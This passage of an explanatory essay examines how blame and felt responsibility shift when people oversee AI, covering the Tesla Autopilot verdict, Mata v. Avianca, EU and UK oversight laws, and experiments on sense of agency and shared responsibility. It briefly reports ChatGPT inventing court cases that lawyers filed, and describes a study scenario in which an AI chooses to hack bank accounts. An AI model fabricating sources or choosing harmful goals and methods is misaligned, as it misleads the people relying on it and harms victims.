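In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the judgment required Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims' side. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla after a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In that case the driver's side was suing, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders.

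Tesla could owe the compensation under strict liability without being culpable. But Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the jury's $200 million punitive award was a judgement that Tesla deserved blame. The jury's percentages had to add up to 100 because they divided the compensation, so they do not show that McGee would have been less to blame if Tesla had behaved worse.

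Business groups argue that the driver alone is to blame. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car in 2019 could have prevented the results of McGee's recklessness, and that misuse does not make a reasonably safe product unsafe. It warns that such verdicts will discourage companies from developing safety technology. The victims' side replies that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and in November Tesla was still asking an appeals court to throw it out (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

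Neither case clearly shows someone who was to blame without feeling responsible. McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," though he later believed that the car's safety systems had malfunctioned. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", which describes what she saw but doesn't show whether she felt responsible. Courts examine what people did and knew, and rarely have reason to ask how far they felt a decision was their own.

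### Lawyers who did not check

Lawyers who submit citations invented by AI have a weaker excuse than either driver. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions made up by ChatGPT. One lawyer said he had not known that it could invent cases. The judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Courts in many countries have since dealt with similar filings, some from people representing themselves.

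The lawyers fined in *Mata* were culpable as well as liable, because the judge found that they had acted in bad faith. They had stood by the invented cases even after the other side and the court questioned whether those cases existed. Even without bad faith, a lawyer who files an invented case is usually negligent, because looking up a decision takes minutes, the lawyer has access to the databases, and nobody can file the document without their approval. Unlike the claims reviewer, the lawyer can check every item they sign for.

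### Assigning and removing duties by statute

Lawmakers can also decide in advance who must oversee an AI system. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its main oversight duties on organisations rather than on the individual overseer. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for areas such as recruitment and public benefits, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

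A regulator can fine an organisation for breaking these rules, which is a form of liability. The Act does not settle whether a particular overseer is culpable for missing an error, but it affects the answer. An overseer who does not check has less of an excuse if the employer provides the training, authority and support that the Act requires. If the employer provides none of them, its breach of the law is evidence in the overseer's favour.

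In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the person in the driving seat of an authorised car a "user-in-charge" while the car is driving itself, and this person commits no offence through the way it drives. But the user must be fit to drive, must take over within a set time if the car signals them to, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A company, which will often be the manufacturer, is responsible to the authorities for how the car drives. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself.

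The immunity itself removes criminal liability, not culpability. But the Act covers only cars that can drive safely without anyone monitoring them, so it also removes the duty to watch the road, and a user who reads a book while the car drives is not neglecting anything. If such a car hits a pedestrian without having asked the user to take over, the user is normally neither liable nor to blame, and there is no reason to want them to feel that they are. McGee could not have used this defence, because Autopilot required him to watch the road throughout.

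### How observers assign blame

Jurors, colleagues and the public also blame people informally, and they may not follow the distinctions philosophers or lawmakers draw. Experiments suggest that a machine's involvement can make them judge its user less harshly, but usually does not remove the blame.

In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl had 149 people in Germany solve logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether to let their own answers decide another person's bonus or to delegate the task. Half could delegate to another participant, and the rest to an algorithm that performed as well as the participants. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4. When a bad result came from an algorithm, choosers received about €1.30 on average, compared with €0.85 when it came from their own work. Delegating to another person made no significant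 difference.

That is weak evidence that people can shift blame to a machine. The average response to failure was still a reward, and the gap between delegating to an algorithm (€1.30) and delegating to a person (€0.83) could be due to chance, given how much the payments varied. The choosers also did not seem to exploit the effect, since they did not delegate to the algorithm significantly more often than to a person.

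Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked people to judge a driver who had crashed. People rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower on a 200-point scale when an AI assistant had been active than when it had been inactive. They still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant, which they regarded as a tool. In a follow-up with a warning system that did not use AI, the driver's rating fell by 17 points, which was not statistically significant in the main test. Longin and colleagues conclude that only AI leads people to share out responsibility, but the two drops are fairly close, so some of the effect may come from having any assistance at all.

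Blame depends more on who chose the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI system that makes money by hacking bank accounts. They varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the method, and asked how much each was to blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
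|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed users a good deal less when the AI chose the method, but blame did not fall further when the AI also chose the goal. They still gave users nearly half the maximum blame for a crime the users had neither ordered nor foreseen. When Carro and Lagnado added the system's developer to the story, participants saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but their view of the AI did not change. A claims reviewer might therefore look less responsible once a panel hears about the people who designed the summaries. But the reviewer approved the denial, whereas the users in these stories never had the chance to approve what the AI did.

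*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) found that people blamed humans and AI systems about equally for bail decisions. In one experiment the human or AI only advised a judge, and in the other it made the decision. Participants agreed much more strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify itself than that it deserved blame or should pay compensation. But participants in the first experiment were not asked about the judge who followed the advice, so the study cannot show whether people blamed the judge less because they blamed the AI.

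Research on doctors comes closer to the situation of someone who has to sign off on a decision. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to find the radiologist legally culpable if an AI system had detected it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Telling them how often the AI made mistakes reduced this effect. A human who disagrees with an AI can therefore receive more blame when the AI is correct.

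*How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) describes a follow-up study with 282 mock jurors. In the case they judged, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist had looked both before and after, 53% thought so. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, so the jurors were responding to how carefully the radiologist seemed to have worked.

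A hospital can therefore reduce the blame its radiologists face by requiring two readings, or increase it by allowing time for only one. But AJMC (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality. The radiologist would then be more like the claims reviewer, whose mistake was to agree with the system.

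## What automation does to the sense of agency

Khomkhunsorn's claim about ownership concerns what a decision is like for the person making it, which jurors and colleagues can judge only from the outside. The part of that experience psychologists have studied most is the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an event. If AI weakens even this basic feeling, it is more plausible that a claims reviewer could stop experiencing denials as their own.

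People report feeling less control when a machine does part of the work. But an indirect measure, based on how people perceive time, has given conflicting results, and psychologists disagree about whether it measures the sense of agency.

### Where the feeling comes from

In *Sense of Agency*, Haggard (2026) distinguishes the experience of agency from the facts about who did what, and from a person's judgement about those facts. Someone can feel that they caused an event when they did not, or cause one without feeling that they did.

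The best-known explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model. When someone flicks a light switch, the brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy to an internal model, which predicts what will follow. The brain compares this prediction with what the senses pick up. If the light comes on as expected, the person feels that they turned it on, but if it comes on ten seconds later, they may suspect a fault or another switch.

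A match between prediction and outcome can't be the whole explanation. Haggard points out that a perfect match leaves no error signal, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive feeling. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) adds that people can feel strongly in control of something outside their bodies if they achieve their goal, even when the details do not match their predictions. The paper suggests that for a driver whose car does some of the steering, the important comparison may be between what the car does and what the driver intended.

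The sense of agency also depends on what happens before the action. It can be stronger when people find an action easy to select or have more alternatives to choose from (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022, *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*). An AI recommendation might therefore both strengthen and weaken it, by making the choice easier but leaving the user less to decide.

People also work out afterwards what they must have done. Someone alone in a room can infer that they turned on the light because nobody else could have, but someone working with an automated system always has another possible cause to consider.

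Automation does not always weaken the sense of agency. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game in which players steered a dot that was very hard to control because it responded after a delay. When software carried out only the players' correct commands, they had less influence over the dot but steered it more successfully, and they felt a stronger sense of agency than when the software carried out every command.

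### Ratings and intentional binding

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt. Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice several conditions in an experiment tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt much the same in all of them. A participant who has just watched an autopilot take over may report less control partly because that seems to be the expected answer.

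Researchers use intentional binding to try to avoid this problem. When people deliberately cause something to happen, they tend to perceive the action and its effect as closer together in time than they really were. In the original method, a participant watches a clock hand that goes round about every two and a half seconds and presses a key whenever they like. A tone sounds 250 milliseconds (ms) later. The participant then reports where the hand was when they pressed the key or, in a separate set of trials, when they heard the tone.

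Suppose that in one trial the participant presses the key when the clock reads 1,000 ms, so the tone sounds at 1,250 ms. They report pressing it at 1,005 ms, which is 5 ms late. People also misjudge the timing of single events, so the researchers need to know how the same participant does when a key press causes no tone, and when a tone sounds without a key press. With invented averages, the results might be:

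| Event judged | Average error when it occurs alone | Average error when the key causes the tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 10 ms early | 5 ms late | 15 ms later |
| Tone | 10 ms late | 35 ms early | 45 ms earlier |

The participant perceives the 250 ms interval between the key press and the tone as about 190 ms, a shift of 60 ms. Researchers take a larger shift as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, but they have to average many trials because individual judgements vary so much.

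An experiment that Haggard describes used this method to show that both prediction and later inference matter. When a key press usually produced a tone, people perceived the press as later than it was even on trials without a tone, so they must have been predicting one. When a tone was less likely, they perceived the press as later only if the tone sounded, so the tone must have changed how they perceived a press that was already over.

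Most studies of automation use a quicker method, in which participants estimate or reproduce the interval between the action and its effect. A shorter estimate means stronger binding.

### An autopilot with four settings

In the founding study of binding and automation, *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory supervised a simulated flight. None of them was an expert at controlling aircraft. On each trial, another aircraft appeared on their route and the software warned them of the conflict.

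At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to implement it. At the second level the software chose the heading, and at the third it also set the heading, so participants only pressed the button. At the highest level the software did everything while they watched. A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and participants estimated the delay between the button press and the message. With full automation there was no button press, so they estimated the delay from a light and sound that marked when the software acted.

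Participants estimated the delay to be longer when the software did more. After nine trials at each level, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, and these ratings fell as automation increased.

At the three levels of automation where participants pressed the button, they performed the same final action and timed the same interval, yet the delay seemed longer when the software had chosen or set the heading for them. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing, planning and carrying out an action all contribute to the sense of agency. That would matter for the claims reviewer, who still signs each denial but no longer works out whether to deny the claim.

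However, the study was small, and the effect of automation on time estimates appeared at real delays of 1,500 and 2,250 ms but not at 750 ms. Participants who had to choose and set a heading were also busier just before the interval began, which might itself have affected their perception of time. The two measures were strongly correlated within each person (−0.84 on average), but with only four levels of automation, any two measures that changed steadily from one level to the next would be strongly correlated.

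The ratings also fell where participants actually did less. Like the students in Douer and Meyer's experiments, who gave themselves less credit when they contributed less, these participants seem to have judged their role fairly accurately. The study therefore supports the view that people are right to feel less responsible at least as well as it supports Khomkhunsorn's view that something has gone wrong.

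### A partner called Bobby

Later experiments found that ratings and binding do not always change together. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) reports two online experiments, which analysed data from 123 and 102 people. A circle grew on the screen, and participants pressed the space bar to stop it before it turned red. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red. In some blocks they worked alone, and in others they had an artificial partner called Bobby, in fact a simple program, which could also stop the circle. The second experiment added blocks in which Bobby only watched.

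When a participant stopped the circle, a tone sounded, and the circle changed colour about a second later. The participant then held down the space bar for as long as that interval had seemed to last, and rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that participants reproduced the interval as shorter than it was, and a lower ratio means stronger binding.

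| Experiment and condition | Rated control | Reproduced interval ÷ real interval |
|---|---|---|
| First: alone | 68.7 | 0.98 |
| First: Bobby could act | 63.5 | 0.91 |
| Second: alone | 71.6 | 0.89 |
| Second: Bobby watched | 69.7 | 0.87 |
| Second: Bobby could act | 62.0 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could act, people reported less control but showed stronger binding. When Bobby only watched, neither measure differed reliably from working alone.

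The fall in rated control is well supported, especially in the second experiment, but the evidence for stronger binding is much weaker. In the first experiment, the difference in binding was about 56 ms on an 800 ms interval. In a Bayesian analysis across both experiments, the data favoured a real difference over no difference by only about three to one. Binding also did not differ reliably between the blocks in which Bobby watched and those in which Bobby could act, so it is unclear whether Bobby's ability to act caused the difference.

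Le and colleagues analysed only the trials in which the participant had stopped the circle and Bobby had done nothing, so the lower ratings can't be explained simply by Bobby doing some of the work. People felt less in control of something they had done by themselves because somebody else could have done it. This is closer to Khomkhunsorn's worry than the autopilot result is, although ratings dropped by only 5 to 10 points. Some participants may also have reasonably thought that control over an outcome includes being the only one who can affect it.

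The drop does not seem to be specific to AI. In *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis with similar experiments, people reported less control with a partner, whether they believed the partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. But Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot that could intervene lowered people's ratings and a mechanical pump did not. People may feel that they share control with a machine only if it seems able to act on its own.

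### Cadets deciding whether to fire

Stopping a circle has no moral stakes. *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, a pilot study by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), tested whether the same effects appear when lives are supposedly at risk. In it, 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators who looked at a grid showing groups of allies and sometimes an enemy. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill allies nearby. If the cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. In one of the harder cases, an attack had a 40% chance of killing each of 20 allies, so it would kill eight on average, three more than holding fire.

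The cadets worked with three levels of support. The lowest only helped them see how close the allies were to the enemy. The next added a scale showing the risk to allies, and the highest also recommended whether to attack. After each set of trials, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average fell from 84 with the least support to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with recommendations, although the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The researchers also measured binding by asking cadets to estimate the delay between confirming a choice and hearing a tone. Binding did not change reliably with the level of support.

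The same group's later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), compared decisions made without AI support, with an "aggressive" AI, and with a "conservative" AI. The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in morally difficult situations, and they rated themselves less responsible with either AI than without one. Binding was stronger in morally difficult trials than in the others.

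This looks like the split that Le and colleagues found, but here the AI lowered the ratings, while binding rose with the moral difficulty of the choice. That rise may not be reliable, because in the pilot binding was weaker in morally difficult trials, although Salatino and colleagues warn that a programming flaw in the pilot may have distributed the delays unevenly between types of trial. The later result may well be the better one, but it needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that moral difficulty strengthens the sense of agency.

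### Why the two measures might disagree

One possible explanation is that the measures reflect different mental processes. Le and colleagues distinguish a low-level feeling of having caused something, which needs no reflection, from a considered judgement about being in control. They think binding reflects the first and ratings the second. With Bobby present, a participant might feel the link between pressing the key and stopping the circle as clearly as ever, yet judge on reflection that control was shared.

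This would explain why ratings fell while binding stayed the same, but not why binding became stronger. Le and colleagues suggest that the brain may keep closer track of a person's own actions when someone else could have produced the same effect. They also suggest that having a choice may have strengthened binding. A participant working alone had to press the key to avoid the worst result, whereas one working with Bobby could wait and hope that Bobby would act. Pressing the key was therefore more of a decision when Bobby was there, and earlier research had found stronger binding when people have more options.

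If either suggestion is right, AI might preserve or even strengthen the reviewer's basic feeling of having acted, while changing what they say about their control. The problem would then be how people interpret their role, which training or clearer instructions might correct. But this explanation depends on a small difference in binding, and other experiments have found the opposite. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, for instance, 28 people shared a task with a human or a machine. Their implicit sense of agency, inferred from time estimates, fell sharply when the partner was a servomotor, a simple motorised device.

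### Whether binding measures agency at all

Many critics think the measures disagree because binding has little to do with agency. According to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study*, this research shows that cause and effect seem closer together in time whenever people link the two, even when experimenters control for intention. Predictability, attention or certainty about what one perceived might explain binding better than agency does.

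Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint action*, describe an earlier virtual-reality experiment in which people passively watched a replica of their own arm press a button. They perceived the interval between the press and the tone that followed as compressed, just as people who pressed the button themselves did. More recently, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* reported greater compression for passive movements than for active ones at delays of 400 and 600 ms, the reverse of intentional binding.

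The results also depend on the procedure. *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences* did not replicate an earlier study's findings, and it notes that the delays at which binding is strongest vary between studies, perhaps because researchers ask people to estimate time in different ways. The autopilot study found no effect at its shortest delay, which fits this pattern.

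Defenders of the measure can point to the original clock experiment, where compression disappeared when participants' movements were passive. Le and colleagues accept that causation alone may produce some binding, but argue that the measure is still useful for voluntary actions if researchers keep the causal link the same in every condition. Their own comparison largely does this, because the participant's key press stopped the circle both with and without Bobby.

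Woolford and Suzuki challenged this defence further by testing people who shared control with a computer. They put 46 students in pairs and gave each student a motorised arm that moved a cursor on a screen. Students used the cursor to press one of two virtual buttons, and a tone sounded 300, 500 or 700 ms later. In some trials, a student controlled the cursor alone. In others, the two students shared it. The cursor stayed midway between their positions, and each could feel the other pulling. In the remaining trials, a computer replaced the partner, picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand towards it, leaving the student little control over the movement.

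At the end, the students rated how far they had felt they were pressing the button intentionally, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.57 when they acted alone, 0.24 with a human partner and −2.24 with the computer. But their time estimates, averaged over the three delays, were almost the same alone (495 ms) as with the computer (488 ms). The time estimates alone would suggest that the students felt as much agency when the computer was dragging their hands as when they moved freely.

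Woolford and Suzuki think binding mainly reflects how predictably a movement leads to its effect. The computer moved smoothly and regularly, so students could tell when the button would go down even though they had not chosen it. The explanation also fits their finding that, in human pairs, students who reported stronger agency showed stronger binding. Those students tended to lead the movement, so they could probably predict it better than their partners.

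Another interpretation is that some students may have decided to go along with the computer, and so acted intentionally. The students also gave their ratings only once, at the end of a session of about an hour. With either kind of partner, their estimates bunched towards the middle of the range, which suggests that they were less able to tell the delays apart. Even so, the gap between the ratings and the time estimates is too large for binding alone to measure how much control people feel when they work with a machine.

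Across these experiments, machines have sometimes weakened binding, sometimes strengthened it and sometimes left it unchanged. People's ratings of their own agency have been more consistent. They fell when an autopilot was more automated, when a partner could intervene, when people used a military decision aid and when a computer pulled their hands. Although these ratings have biases, they are better evidence than binding that automation changes how people see their own part in what happens.

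### From a key press to a decision

A measure of the sense of agency that applied only to pressing a key would reveal little about moral ownership, even if it were perfect. Haggard gives the example of someone who books a trip abroad by clicking a button on a travel website. The click is a simple movement with an immediate result, but it serves a distant and complicated goal. He notes that few experiments have studied how the feeling of control over the movement relates to control over the goal.

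The claims reviewer is in a similar position. When they click to deny a claim, the screen closes it at once, so the result matches their prediction exactly. The harm to the patient comes weeks later, whereas the delays in the binding experiments were all under three seconds.

Felt ownership also involves a person's reasons. A reviewer who denied claims by tossing a coin could feel fully in control of every click without feeling that any of the decisions reflected their own judgement. A surgeon who tells a robot to make an incision may feel that the decision to operate was entirely hers, even if she has little sense of moving the blade. Berberian and colleagues came closest to studying this kind of ownership when they found that choosing the heading affected how people experienced the button press. But their participants were choosing how to avoid another aircraft in a simulator, not deciding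 what they owed to someone who might be harmed.

Failures to act are even harder to fit into this research. According to Haggard, legal systems often assume that people plead guilty or not guilty depending on whether they felt a sense of agency over the event. That assumption may hold for someone who threw a punch, but it does not fit a night guard who forgot to check a door or a reviewer who never opened the file, because neither performed an action they could have felt in control of. Much of the harm that worries critics of automation comes from such omissions, and a person can be to blame for one without any distortion in their sense of agency.

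The experiments were also short, whereas Khomkhunsorn's argument is about people who work with reliable AI for a long time. Pagliari and colleagues suggest that losing the sense of agency could be a form of moral disengagement, but an hour-long experiment with an unfamiliar program cannot show what happens to someone after years of signing denials. The cadets' ratings are the most relevant evidence because they were about responsibility for decisions rather than control over a movement. They suggest that advice from a machine can make people say they are less responsible for a choice that is still theirs, whether or not it changes their perception of time.

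## How responsible people feel for decisions made with AI

The Belgian cadets felt less responsible when an AI supported them than when they decided unaided. Other experiments have compared an AI with a human colleague, a restrictive AI with a permissive one, or people's judgements of themselves with their judgements of others. Some participants felt less responsible with AI, some took a larger share of the responsibility and some felt about the same. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the experiments made different comparisons.

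### When only one option is left

The drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* tested what happens when software narrows a person's choices. Its 274 online participants watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. Something went wrong in each video, such as a low battery or strong wind, and an alert sounded. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared, such as landing the drone or flying higher. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, the AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

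In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available, so people with one option could hardly make a mistake. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. People with one option agreed less than people in each of the other groups. Cutting the options from six to four or two made no significant difference.

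The experiment fits both Khomkhunsorn's position and that of his opponents. He could cite it as a case where a human is formally in charge but does not feel that the outcome is theirs. His opponents could reply that the AI had taken away nearly all of that person's control. People with one option could still reject it, much as the claims reviewer can refuse to sign, but rejecting it would not have saved the drone. Across all four groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Those with one option also agreed less that they had caused the crash, could have prevented it, had understood it or could have foreseen it. Control and knowledge are the usual conditions for moral responsibility, so their low ratings may have been a sensible judgement.

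It is less clear that the other groups' ratings were accurate. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, yet people who had a choice felt more responsible for it. They could not have known that every option would fail, so how responsible they felt seems to have depended on the choice they appeared to have. An employer could exploit this by leaving a useless second option on the screen, which might keep overseers feeling responsible without giving them more control. *Don't blame me* warns against such "pseudo-choices".

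Before the last round, people with one option had also seen almost every drone survive, whereas the others had crashed more of them by choosing badly, which may have made them more inclined to blame themselves. Every group worked with the AI, so the study needed another group who lost the same options to a mechanical fault or a human supervisor to show whether it matters that an AI removed them.

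*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that people with one option also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful. Both effects grew over the ten rounds. This slightly supports Khomkhunsorn's expectation that such feelings deepen with time, although a typical session lasted only 40 minutes. Some people resist losing control, however. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers whose main job was to enter information into an AI system and tell applicants its decisions. The officers began manipulating the information to regain influence over the decisions.

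### Excuses for oneself but not for others

People may also use an AI to excuse themselves but not accept the same excuse from others. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) tested this in three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants, who judged imagined cases in which a person and an AI had both played a part in something wrong.

The second study gives the clearest result. Participants imagined that either they or a stranger called Riley had $10 to divide with someone else. The person with the money first asked Delphi, an AI that gives moral verdicts, about keeping $8 and giving away $2. Delphi called this split ethical in one version and unethical in another, and the person went ahead with it in both. Participants then rated how bad that person should feel and how much blame that person deserved, on scales from −50 to 50, where lower numbers meant harsher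 judgments.

| Delphi's verdict on the selfish split | Judging oneself | Judging Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People judged themselves about nine points more leniently than Riley when Delphi had approved the split, but were harsher on themselves when it had disapproved. They did not seem to accept Delphi's approval as an excuse for Riley, and judged Riley more severely when Delphi had approved than when it had not.

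This asymmetry could lead to people being blamed for decisions they don't feel responsible for. Suppose that ten claims reviewers have each signed a wrongful denial that the system recommended. Each thinks that the system misled them, but that the other nine should have opened the file. All ten are open to criticism from their colleagues, yet none feels that their own denial was really theirs. This can happen without any change in their actual responsibility, because people ordinarily judge themselves kindly. The asymmetry doesn't show whether the reviewers are too easy on themselves or too hard on each other.

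Dong and Bocian conclude that people attribute more responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's, but they never asked participants directly how responsible the AI was. In their first study, participants imagined that they or someone called Alex had set a self-driving Tesla to its "Assertive" mode and that it had hit a pedestrian. Participants then rated the car's abilities, such as sensing its surroundings, and these ratings served as a proxy for its responsibility. The ratings averaged 3.9 out of 7 when participants judged themselves and 3.5 when they judged Alex. In the second study, Dong and Bocian took the effect of Delphi's approval as evidence that participants transferred responsibility to the AI.

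The differences in blame were also sometimes small. In the Tesla study, people rated themselves at −32.6 and Alex at −36.0, and the statistical tests seem to treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people, which would make a small difference look more certain than it is. Most importantly, no participant imagined getting the same approval from a human adviser, and a friend who said the $8 split was fair might have been just as good an excuse.

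### A larger share with an AI teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who processed loan applications in a team with either an AI system or another employee. An investigation at the bank then found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story didn't show which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two, usually with three sliders that ran from 0 to 100.

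In the fourth study, half of the participants imagined being on the team, and half read about an employee called Jo. The table shows the average responsibility they gave to themselves or Jo.

| Person judged | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |

People gave the human 9 or 10 points more when the teammate was an AI. In the other studies, the increase was 7 to 14 points. It appeared whether the team had falsified financial information or made a filing error that forced another team to work overtime.

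Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to autonomy. An employee can question a decision or refuse to go along with it, whereas an AI seems to act within limits other people have set. In their second study, ratings of how independently each teammate could act statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility.

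However, the sliders measured each teammate's share of the responsibility, and a person's share can rise even as they feel less responsible. Suppose people rated each teammate separately from 0 to 100. Someone working with a colleague might give both of them 60, which makes their own share 50%. With an AI, the same person might give themselves 40 and the AI 30. Their share would rise to 57% (40 ÷ 70), although they felt a third less responsible. The result from Nyilasy and colleagues is therefore compatible with experiments in which people felt less responsible with AI. It does count against the idea that people will shift responsibility to a machine whenever they can.

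The fourth study also included a comparison that Dong and Bocian did not make. Participants gave themselves less responsibility than they gave Jo, by 8.5 points with an AI teammate and 9.8 points with a human one, and the difference between these gaps could easily be due to chance. The study therefore provides no evidence that people went easier on themselves when their partner was an AI. The result may differ from that of the Delphi study because Delphi had explicitly approved the selfish choice, whereas the bank story did not include the AI's recommendation.

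These participants had done nothing wrong and lost nothing by accepting responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their studies and included no condition in which someone processed the loans alone. If the effect does occur in real workplaces, they warn that employees could take on too much responsibility for failures that came from the system. Elish also worried about operators who blame themselves.

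### Alone, with a person or with a machine

*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018 working paper, published in a journal in 2019) used a real decision and all three baselines. In a laboratory at the University of Jena, 399 people, mostly students, played a game about dividing money. The decision-maker could take €12 and leave another participant €2, or choose an equal split in which everyone received €10. Some decided alone. Others decided with a second person, and the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it. In the third version, a computer made the second person's choice, picking the unequal split as often as people had in earlier sessions.

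Before learning the outcome, decision-makers rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt for it and how guilty they would feel if the unequal split went ahead. The table shows the differences between the average ratings, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Difference in responsibility | Difference in guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with a human partner | +14.1 (7.6 to 20.5) | +5.0 (−6.1 to 16.1) |
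| Computer partner, compared with a human partner | −2.4 (−8.9 to 4.2) | +0.9 (−10.4 to 12.2) |

People felt clearly less responsible when they shared the decision, but it made little difference whether they shared it with a person or a computer. Kirchkamp and Strobel did not report a direct comparison between deciding alone and deciding with a computer, but going by the two figures, people felt about 16 points more responsible alone. The study found no clear difference in guilt between any of the versions, though the intervals are wide enough to allow for differences of about ten points in either direction.

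The fall in felt responsibility could again be accurate, because someone deciding alone could impose the unequal split, but someone with a partner needed the partner's agreement. Kirchkamp and Strobel also made the computer as simple and predictable as they could. It had no record of being right and no hidden reasoning, so the experiment did not test whether a reliable or opaque AI makes people feel less responsible than a human partner does.

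### What the AI replaces

The results are more consistent when we group the studies by what they compared the AI with, whose responsibility participants judged, and whether participants performed the task or imagined it.

| Study | AI compared with | Person judged | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Deciding alone | Oneself | Performed | Less responsibility with the computer |
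| Kirchkamp and Strobel | A human partner | Oneself | Performed | No clear difference |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A human teammate | Oneself and others | Imagined | A larger share with the AI |
| *Don't blame me* | An AI that left more options | Oneself | Performed | Less responsibility with one option |
| Dong and Bocian | An AI that disapproved | Oneself and others | Imagined | Approval excused oneself but not others |

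People tend to feel less responsible when they make a decision with an AI than when they make it alone, as the Belgian cadets did. But they tend to feel about as responsible with an AI partner as with a human one, or more responsible.

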